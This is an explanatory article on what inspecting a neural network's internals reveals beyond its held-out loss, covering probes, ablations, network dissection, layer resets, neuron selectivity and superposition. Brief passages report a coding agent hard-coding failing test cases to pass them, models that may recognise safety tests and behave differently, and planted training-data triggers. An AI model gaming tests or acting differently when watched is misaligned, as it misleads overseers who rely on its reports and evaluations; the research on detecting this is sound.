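# What looking inside a trained neural network adds to its out-of-sample loss

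## What out-of-sample loss measures and what it leaves open

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An algorithm trains the network by running it on examples, measuring the error, changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many thousands of times. A network that sorts inputs into categories (cat or dog, spam or not spam) is called a classifier, and an input's correct category is called its label.

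A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Image networks mostly use channels instead. A channel applies one small filter at every position of the picture, producing a map of activations. The last layer gives a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Engineers built in the layers, neurons and channels, so these are the obvious parts to examine, but they may not be the right ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons often respond to several kinds of thing, and that some representations in language models may span several layers.

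People usually judge a trained classifier by its out-of-sample loss, also known as test loss or held-out loss, without looking inside it. They set some labelled data aside before training, run the trained network on it and average the errors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of networks, think this number leaves out a good deal that matters.

### The average and its guarantee

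Let P be the distribution that the data come from, so that each draw from P is an input x together with its label y. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of network f on that draw, a number that is larger the worse the answer is. The lecture notes in Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* define the test loss as an expectation over P:

L(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute L(f) directly, because nobody has all of P, but the average loss over n test items gives an estimate. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(f) is the network's true error rate and the estimate is the share of test items it got wrong.

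How far off can the estimate be? Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, answers with an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. In its two-sided form:

Pr( |estimate − true error rate| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000 and the right-hand side set to 0.05, t is 0.0136. So a classifier that gets 8% of 10,000 test items wrong has, at 95% confidence, a true error rate between about 6.6% and 9.4%. Margins are much wider for small test sets. *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives one-sided margins of 39 percentage points for ten items, 12 for a hundred and 4 for a thousand.

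This result is strong because it doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network or on whether the rule it learned is sensible. It does require a loss with an upper limit, which the error rate has and some other losses lack. It also requires a classifier that nobody chose by looking at the test set. If a team tries 20 classifiers on the same items, and each has an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one score is misleading is 64%. In practice, reusing a test set seems to do less damage than one might fear. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, a 2019 paper, notes that models that did better on an old test set also did better on a new one.

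The most troublesome condition is that the test items must come from the same P as the inputs the network will later receive. Under distribution shift, when the two distributions differ, the inequality gives no bound. Even without a shift, rare inputs barely affect an average. A type of input with a frequency of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 test items (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000). Failing on every input of that type raises the network's true error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. The average is still correct, but it offers little reassurance if the rare input is a phrase that someone planted in the training data to trigger bad behaviour.

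### Two cues that always agree

A small example shows how networks with the same loss can differ. The label y is either −1 or +1. The input is two cues, x1 and x2, each also −1 or +1, and both cues equal y in all the data collected so far. The network outputs a score s, and its answer is +1 if s is positive and −1 if s is negative. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·s)), which is large for confident mistakes.

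Three networks compute the scores s = 2·x1, s = 2·x2 and s = x1 + x2. On the collected data, y·s is 2 on every item for all three, so each has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.127. Suppose the data then change so that x1 still equals y, but x2 is 1 or −1 at random with equal probability.

| Score | Loss while both cues equal y | Loss once x2 is random | Score when x1 = +1, x2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
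| 2·x1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | +2 |
| 2·x2 | 0.127 | 1.127 | −2 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.127 | 0.410 | 0 |

The network that uses only x1 performs as before. The one that uses only x2 is now confidently wrong half the time, with a loss of 2.127 on each wrong item. The one that adds the cues is right when they agree. When they disagree, its score is zero and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693.

A bigger test set would not have helped, because even a billion more items from the original source would give a loss of 0.127 in all three cases. Training doesn't favor one cue over the other either. The two cues are identical in the data, so gradient descent updates their weights identically, and the difference between the weights stays at its initial value. Researchers call this underspecification, and it also occurs in real text classifiers.

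The weights, however, are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and anyone who reads them can work out the losses under the shift before any shifted input exists. This meets Sharkey and colleagues' demanding definition of understanding, under which knowing a network's mechanism lets someone predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. The weights are easy to interpret here because there are only two per network and the inputs are already named. The last column of the table shows that testing one input on which the cues disagree gives the same knowledge without inspecting the weights, provided that someone thinks of that input.

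### When the inside makes no difference to behaviour

The three networks above are different functions that agree only on the inputs in the data, so other inputs can reveal the difference. Some networks compute the same function in different ways. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, each of which passes on x1 with weight 1, gives the same score as the network with score 2·x1 for every possible input. Rare cases, distribution shift and adversarial inputs therefore can't distinguish the two.

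He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, construct a less trivial pair of networks. One has four noisy units and is recurrent, meaning that its activations feed back into the network. The other is a chain with no feedback. At a chosen delay after the input, the two give every output with the same probability, so trials that set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which is which, however many are run. Recording from a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units does so after about four.

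In the same preprint, He and colleagues also examined 30 small trained recurrent networks that track whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. All 30 are 100% accurate. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer, meaning that copying in those units' activations from a run on another string makes the output nearly always follow that other string. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

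If two networks do the same thing on all their inputs, knowing how they differ inside doesn't help predict what they will do on those inputs. It can still matter to someone who plans to change the networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper, proposes that a network can hold one function in several redundant fragments, tangled up with fragments of other functions, so that behaviours that ought to be independent affect each other. If that hypothesis is right, two networks with equal scores today could respond quite differently to further training. That claim is about future versions of the networks and needs its own evidence.

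### Watching, reading out and intervening

"Looking inside" covers three activities that support claims of different strength. The first is observing activations and noting which inputs make a neuron respond. The second is reading information out of activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. The third is intervening, by switching a neuron off (an ablation) or overwriting its activation with one from another input, and seeing what happens to the output.

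A neuron can predict the label perfectly without affecting the network's score. Suppose the network with score 2·x1 has one hidden neuron that copies x1 and a second that copies x2 but has an outgoing weight of zero. Observation suggests that the second neuron is important, since it is +1 exactly when the label is +1, and a probe on it predicts the label with perfect accuracy. But setting its activation to zero leaves the score unchanged on every input, because its outgoing weight is zero. Setting the first neuron's activation to zero instead reduces the score to zero and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.693, the same loss as giving both labels equal probability.

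*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, about intervention, and about what would have happened in one particular case. Observing and probing both yield associations. If an activation is associated with an output, the activation may cause the output, or something earlier may cause both. In the paper's example, a language model refuses harmful requests, and a probe on one of its layers predicts the refusals accurately. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the layer's activations and the refusal. An intervention removes this ambiguity because the experimenter sets the activation regardless of what the earlier layers did, so any resulting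 change in the output is caused by the edit.

Interventions can also mislead. In the network with score x1 + x2, silencing the neuron for x2 leaves accuracy on the original data at 100%, because x1 alone still gives the right sign, but raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.313. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would conclude from separate tests that each neuron is useless, although the network can do nothing with both silenced. Joshi and colleagues are strict about positive results too. If an edit changes how often a model refuses, that shows the effect of that edit on the tested prompts. It does not show that the edited part is *the* refusal mechanism or guarantee the same effect on new kinds of prompts.

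### The case for inspection

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four limits of judging models by their behaviour. Some of these limits are better arguments for looking inside than others.

One objection to relying on benchmarks is that test items leak into the training data of large models, and that models reach the top of a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it was supposed to measure. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists similar complaints from critics, who say that models come to exploit quirks of the data. These problems are real, but leakage breaks the conditions of the guarantee that out-of-sample loss provides, and the natural remedy is fresh, harder test items.

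Another limit is that a model can reach the same high score with a brittle rule as with a sound one, as in the example of the two cues. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper, measures such a case by comparing a model that has a schema (a description of the available data fields) with a baseline that has none and, according to the paper, lacks the intended algorithm. The baseline still gets 93.5% of field names right, and the gap in ordinary accuracy is 5 points. On a set of checks on the models' internals, the gap is 17 points, with 76% for the model with the schema and 59% for the baseline. These checks separate the models more clearly than accuracy does, but the model that is supposed to have the right algorithm still fails about a quarter of them. One of the checks also penalises computation that is spread out rather than localised, which is not obviously a fault.

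Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may recognise a safety test and behave differently in it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, argues that in that case a finite set of behavioural tests can fit several hypotheses about what is going on inside the model. The remaining limit that Barez and colleagues raise concerns control, because an engineer may have to find where a piece of knowledge sits in a model to remove it and leave the rest intact. This is true, but it concerns repairing a model, which a test score was never meant to do.

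The survey adds that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and it describes verifying an absence as a job for mechanistic analysis. This seems optimistic, because the survey also acknowledges that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism someone has found is the only one at work. Until that changes, failing to find a capability inside the network is also weak evidence that the model lacks it.

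A more demanding version of the case comes from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want interpretability to serve as evaluation in its own right, and they name three uses for it, each with a standard that it would have to meet:

- To repair a known fault, one needs a falsifiable claim about its cause, one that an intervention could prove wrong.
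- To detect a faulty mechanism behind answers that look fine, one needs a reproducible finding, which comes out the same across runs and still holds on other data.
- To predict failures that nobody has seen yet, one needs an interpretation that states in advance what the network will do under new conditions.

Their main example is a translation system. English "the doctor" has no gender and Spanish requires one, so the system writes *el doctor*. If a certain neuron causes the masculine form, it might be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron's activations fit both readings equally well. This is the two-cue problem again, now inside the network, and it is a serious difficulty for using inspection to get around the limits of the data. The weights were enough to resolve the problem for x1 and x2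 because those inputs had names. A neuron deep in a real network has no name, so researchers must infer what it represents from its responses to inputs. If two properties always occur together in those inputs, researchers can't tell which one the neuron responds to. In this example, they need a sentence about a female doctor or about a man who isn't a doctor.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods on reproducibility, falsifiability and prediction, and none currently meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show which words a language model weighs most, fail all three. Probing gets a clear pass only for reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to base its output on concepts that experts chose, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,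 fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" for the other two. In one failure they cite, a refusal feature that researchers had identified on chat-formatted text did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

### What better behavioural tests could do instead

A simpler response to the two cues is to write a better test. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue for this in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, where they discuss AI agents, systems that take many steps in an environment. They start from much the same complaint as the interpretability researchers. A metric M fails to identify a property if two agents have the same value of M but differ in the property. They propose also measuring something about the agents' behaviour, B, that differs whenever the property does. With the two cues, M is the loss on the original data, the property is which cue the network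 uses, and B is the score on one input where the cues disagree.

Several of their cases don't require looking inside the network. In one, two coding agents make a failing program pass its unit tests. One agent hard-codes the cases that failed and the other fixes the bug, a difference visible in their edits. In robotics, they cite a comparison in which a minimal controller that ignores its sensors rivals elaborate learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When noise is added to the sensors, the learned controllers get sharply worse while the simple one keeps working.

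Cherep and colleagues call interpretability complementary to this work and do not claim that behavioural tests can replace it. One could go further and argue that richer tests would find most of what inspection finds with less effort, but this depends on finding the right inputs. If an internal difference matters for behaviour, behaviour differs on some input, and running a model on an input takes little compute. Barez and colleagues list compute, researchers' time and slow iteration as drawbacks of mechanistic work. But to write the test for x2, somebody has to suspect x2. That is trivial with two cues, but a photograph has thousands of pixels and no list of the cues in it, and the input that would expose a bad rule may be one that no tester has any reason to try.

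Cherep and colleagues note that mechanistic findings have their own weakness, because they are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. For example, nobody can predict what two parity networks will get wrong just from knowing that one uses three units and the other uses two. Cherep and colleagues think it is natural to find a pattern with a behavioural test first, then use mechanistic analysis to explain how the network produces it. In the two-cue example, the analysis can also come first, since the weight of 2 on x2 shows which one input is worth testing.

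## Which layers and channels an image classifier depends on

An image classifier has millions of weights and takes pixels as input, so nobody can read its rule off the weights as in the two-cue example. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tried to find out which parts of such a network matter for which answers. They mainly studied VGG-16, a widely used design with 13 layers of channels followed by three layers of ordinary neurons. Their copy learned from Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, runway and ski resort. It gets 53.3% of held-out photographs right, compared with 0.27% for guessing. That score doesn't show whether the network recognises a ski resort by the snow, the buildings or something no person would think of.

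### Naming a channel

The last layer of channels has 512 of them, and each produces a 14 × 14 map of activations for every photograph. Bau and colleagues give each channel a name with a method they call network dissection:

1. Run the network on held-out photographs and enlarge the channel's maps to a higher resolution.
2. Find the threshold t that the channel's activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all the photographs, and mark the positions above it.
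3. Run a separate segmentation network, which labels every pixel with what it shows, and mark the positions where a concept such as snow appears.
4. Divide the area that has both marks by the area that has at least one. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.

For channel u and concept c, with a the activation at a position and s equal to 1 where the concept appears, the score is:

IoU(u, c) = P(s = 1 and a > t) / P(s = 1 or a > t).

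They repeat this for 1,825 concepts and name the channel after the highest-scoring concept, ignoring scores under 4%. In the last layer of channels, they find matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Channel 150 matches airplanes with an IoU of 9%, although the training data has only scene labels, such as "runway" and "hangar", and no labels for airplanes.

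A low score such as 9% may be due to the method rather than the channel. The channel's marks always cover 1% of all positions, so if a concept covers 10% of positions, even a channel that responds only to that concept can't score above 10%. A concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions can never reach the 4% cut-off. The segmentation network is also rather inaccurate, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects.

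Bau and colleagues tested the airplane channel on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs labeled by object. A threshold on the channel's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the name fits, though the name is only the best match on a list, and some channels respond to several unrelated things.

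### Removing channels

Dissection only observes the network, so it can't show whether the network uses its airplane channel. To test that, Bau and colleagues set a channel's output to zero, changed nothing else, and measured accuracy again for each scene class without retraining. For ski resorts, accuracy means how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally so that random guessing scores 50%.

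The four channels whose individual removal did the most damage turned out to be ones that dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced ski resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The effects of removing larger groups were more striking:

| Channels removed, out of 512 | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
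| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 channels most important for ski resorts leaves the network hardly able to recognise one, but barely changes its overall accuracy. If only those 20 are kept, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as before and almost nothing else. The ranking came from training photographs and the accuracies from held-out ones, so the result isn't an artefact of picking channels that happened to matter for the test photographs. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

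The middle row also shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on one class. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It actually fell by 0.7 points, so these 20 channels also help the network classify some other scenes.

Accuracy on each class is easy to measure without opening the network, but it doesn't show what the network relies on. A tester could edit the snow out of photographs of ski resorts and check whether the network still recognises them. That test is easy to think of, but for a class with less obvious cues, dissection and ablation together provide a list of cues to test.

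Ablation shows that the network needs a certain channel, and dissection shows that the channel tends to respond to snow, but neither shows that the network needs the channel *because* it responds to snow. In another experiment in the paper, Bau and colleagues altered a ski resort photograph, too slightly to see, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree channels fell, and those of the bed, head and sofa channels rose. Over 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important for the original class and for the wrong one, which supports the ablation results. But the snow was still plainly visible in the altered photograph, so "snow detector" describes the channel's behaviour on ordinary photographs and not on inputs designed to fool the network.

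### What a probe finds at each layer

Bau and colleagues found most of the object channels in the last layer of channels, while channels for parts of objects were most varied two layers earlier. A different way to compare layers is to ask how easily one could read the answer out of each. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate probe to every layer k of a network. If h is the list of activations in that layer, the probe computes:

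f(h) = softmax(W·h + b).

W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Alain and Bengio train each probe to predict the same labels as the network and block the training signal from reaching the network, so training the probes doesn't change it.

They applied this to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier built from blocks that each add a correction to their input, trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong on 99% of held-out images. After the first block the error was 94%, after the tenth 67%, and after the sixteenth and last 31%. The error fell almost steadily from block to block, even though the training loss is computed only from the final layer's output.

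Later blocks may all depend on the work of an early block, even if a linear classifier applied to that early block's output has a 94% error. Each layer computes everything from the previous layer's output, so it cannot contain more information about the label than that layer does. The error falls from block to block because the information gets easier for a linear classifier to use.

Low probe error can also mislead, because it doesn't prove that the network learned anything at that layer. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% after layers with random weights. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network's probe errors with those from the same network before training.

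Alain and Bengio deliberately built a digit classifier with far too many layers, 128 of them with 128 neurons each. A network this deep normally fails to train, but ordinary training worked once they added a skip connection, a direct link that bypasses the first half of the network. Probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half. Its weights weren't zero, but the network had learned to classify digits without those layers.

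The loss did not reveal this, and if the first half really has no effect on the answer, no other test of inputs and outputs could reveal it either. An engineer who is paying to run 128 layers would want to know. The probes alone don't quite establish that the first half has no effect, since a linear probe misses information present in a more complicated form. The direct check is to remove the layers and measure the error again.

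### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, intervened on whole layers. A network with D layers starts training with random weights θ₁⁰, …, θ_D⁰ and ends with trained weights θ₁, …, θ_D. Their first test, re-initialisation, puts one layer d back to its own starting values and keeps the trained weights everywhere else:

(θ₁, …, θ_{d−1}, θ_d⁰, θ_{d+1}, …, θ_D).

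Their second test, re-randomisation, gives layer d fresh random weights from the same distribution. They don't retrain the network after either test. They call a layer "critical" if the error rises sharply and "ambient" if it hardly changes.

In a small digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, replacing any layer's weights with fresh random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring the first layer's starting weights also did serious damage, but any one of the other layers could be restored to its starting weights with little harm. Those starting weights were random too, but they still worked because the rest of the network had adapted to them during training. The network therefore still uses its later layers, but it can do without the training of any one of them. Removing a layer would instead test whether the network needs that layer at all.

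How far a layer had moved during training didn't predict whether it was critical. The design of the network mattered more. In VGG networks the critical layers were near the input, whereas in residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, they were spread out, often at the first block of each stage, where the size of the activation maps changes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the effect over the remaining blocks, and also trained networks in which those blocks either stayed at their starting values or were missing altogether. The error rates, in per cent, were:

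| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset, average | Blocks never trained | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, is a much easier task than ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, losing what one block has learned barely harms the deeper network, and a network without those blocks is less than a point worse. The blocks matter more on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, the increase averages 3.8 points but varies widely, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points.

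Layers that are safe to reset one at a time may not be safe to reset together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually ambient layers of a deep residual network at once, the network performed badly. With a better choice of layers, such as every other block, they could reset about half of them at once. Evidence that a layer's training is dispensable therefore applies only when the other layers are intact, and an engineer can't safely remove all such layers together.

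### The dispute over selective channels

Bau and colleagues' results suggest that the channels worth studying are the ones with a clear meaning. Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reported evidence against that view. They measured how strongly a channel or neuron prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

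Here μ_max is the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A channel with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds to only a single class has a selectivity of 1.

DeepMind (2018) reported that highly selective neurons were no more important than others. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and the rise in test loss when it was removed was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

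In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues compare networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which can reach near-perfect training accuracy only by memorising. As the researchers removed more channels in random order, the memorising networks lost their training accuracy sooner. These networks were also more sensitive to noise in their activations. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random disturbance is more likely to hit something the network needs. They call this reliance on "single directions", where a direction is the activation of one neuron or a weighted combination of several.

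A held-out test set exposes memorisation immediately, so measuring robustness to ablation may only be useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with different settings, this robustness had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When Morcos and colleagues used it to choose one setting from random groups of 48, the choice was among the best five 83% of the time, and its accuracy was on average about one point below the best. Robustness to ablation is therefore a decent substitute for out-of-sample loss on a simple dataset, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the loss.

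### One class or all classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that much of the disagreement about selectivity comes from what researchers measure after the ablation. They confirmed that a channel's selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed, then measured accuracy on each class separately. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, here trained on scenes, removing one channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

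For more than half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. More selective channels tended to have a larger effect on the class they affected most. So selective channels aren't especially important to average accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues found, but particular classes do depend on a few channels, as Bau and colleagues found.

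The two papers also measure different kinds of specialisation. A channel that detects snow may respond to many wintry scenes, so its selectivity for any one of them would be low. Bau and colleagues found that the channels with the clearest meanings tend to be important to many classes. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be damaged most by removing a channel, using measures such as selectivity and dissection scores. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right for 38% to 39% of channels. Predicting the class without ablation was therefore far more accurate than guessing among 365 classes, but still wrong for most channels.

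Zhou and colleagues also tested whether channels are the right parts to remove. They rotated the layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of channels, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. This did less damage to individual classes than removing a real channel, so some of the specialisation in this network is in the channels themselves. Training with dropout, which switches off a random half of the channels at each step, spread information about each class more evenly and left fewer channels that matched a concept.

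### Spare copies and the first epoch

Redundancy, as in the network that added its two cues, is another reason to distrust tests that remove single channels. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes this point against earlier ablation studies, including Morcos's own. Removing channels in groups reduces this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five channels that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had a negligible effect.

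Leavitt and Morcos also objected that ablation can only show what a finished network uses. It can't show whether a network needs to learn selective channels in the first place. To test that, they changed the loss that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity).

The training loss combines cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with a selectivity term weighted by α. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Penalising selectivity cut its average by a factor of 2.5 in a CIFAR-10 network without changing test accuracy, and the network lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity was close to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty improved another network's accuracy by over 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered every network's accuracy. The penalty did not simply move the selectivity into combinations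 of channels, at least not linear ones.

So a good image classifier doesn't need selective channels. Bau and colleagues can still be right about their network, because removing those 20 channels does destroy its ability to recognise ski resorts. Another network might do the same job with information spread over hundreds of channels. Neither out-of-sample loss nor a dissection of only one network would distinguish the two.

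In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the class selectivity of channels in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, the first pass through the training data. In the early and middle parts of the network, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs, though not to zero, while in the last part it stayed high.

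Removing the most selective channels from the early and middle parts of the network did more harm in those first epochs than later. In the finished network, removing them from these parts did less harm than removing random channels, as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted. In the last part, removing the most selective channels did more harm than removing random ones. This also fits the VGG-16 results, since Bau and colleagues removed channels from the last convolutional layer.

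Ranadive and colleagues then strongly penalized selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network. Final accuracy was clearly lower when the penalty began at the start of training, but nearly normal when it began after one epoch or later. They conclude that the selective channels in those parts are left over from a brief period when the network needed them, perhaps because early in training it behaves almost like a linear function and uses crude shortcuts.

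The timing is well supported, but the explanation is more speculative. Early training is also sensitive to other disturbances, such as corrupted labels, so some of the harm may come from disturbing the network at that stage. A weak penalty from the start made little difference, and a network whose strong penalty ended after a few epochs slowly recovered. Still, neither the final loss nor an ablation of the finished network could have shown this history.

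### Recent work on groups and contributions

Newer studies mostly examine groups of channels or neurons, and many use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information between them. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that scoring neurons one at a time misses their joint effects. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing sets of connected neurons selected by its method lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81 points. The gap resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet.

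An image classifier can have a lot of redundancy even after the channels that a sensible ranking puts first are removed. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by the share of their image information that falls on the tail of one Birman cat, then applies that ranking to other photographs of Birmans. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of the right class was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when the tail channels were removed last. The tail channels matter more than others, but the network was still fairly confident without them, so it would be wrong to say that it recognises Birmans by their tails.

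*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares two ways of finding the parts of a vision transformer that matter for a class. One looks for the activation patterns most closely associated with the class, and the other looks for patterns in how much each part *contributes* to the output. In the deeper half of the network, removing the activation patterns hurt other classes more than the intended class, while removing the contribution patterns affected the intended class more selectively. The test used only ten images per class, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In those layers, the parts most active for a class often worked against that answer, so someone judging by activity alone would have mistaken them for evidence for it.

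## What one neuron responds to: the cat-and-car neuron

Network dissection showed that some channels respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a channel in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers designed in 2014. The channel responds strongly to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, one of the people who had made it famous argued that the field, himself included, had misread it.

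### How the Circuits researchers read it

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Circuits project, an attempt to understand InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. With each channel counted as one neuron, the network has about 10,000, few enough for a group of people to go through.

One of their main tools is feature visualisation, which makes an artificial picture that excites a neuron as much as possible. It starts from random noise x and changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation a(x), while the network's weights stay fixed:

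x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x.

Here η is a small step size. After many steps, with extra constraints that keep the picture smooth, the noise turns into something like a curve, a wheel or a dog's snout. The researchers also look for the real photographs that excite the neuron most, in case the artificial picture is misleading. Finally, they trace the weights that connect the neuron to earlier ones. One neuron that responds to cars, for example, has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its filter and from wheel detectors in the lower part, which is consistent with the pictures.

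The cat-and-car neuron responded to cats' faces, car fronts and cats' legs. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an article on the introductory site AISafety.info, explains that feature visualisation seemed to rule out the possibility that the neuron was responding to a feature common to all three. It had produced separate pictures resembling a cat, a car and a furry leg, rather than one strange picture of whatever cats and cars share.

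A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* reports that mysterious neurons usually turned out to have a simple explanation, but treats polysemantic neurons as an exception and a major challenge for the project. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each have three meanings, the weight between them could concern any of nine pairs.

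The same paper described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into a set of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature across neurons that mainly detect other things. The standard view soon became that neurons in language models are polysemantic too. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described polysemanticity as widespread and a fundamental challenge to interpreting single neurons.

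### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping combinations of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to store three features, A, B and C, each either present (1) or absent (0). It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

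A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The two activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer recovers a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Activations | Totals for A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
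| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, each loses half its strength, because each direction has an overlap of −0.5 with the others. This loss is called interference. When all three are present, the signals cancel and the layer stores nothing.

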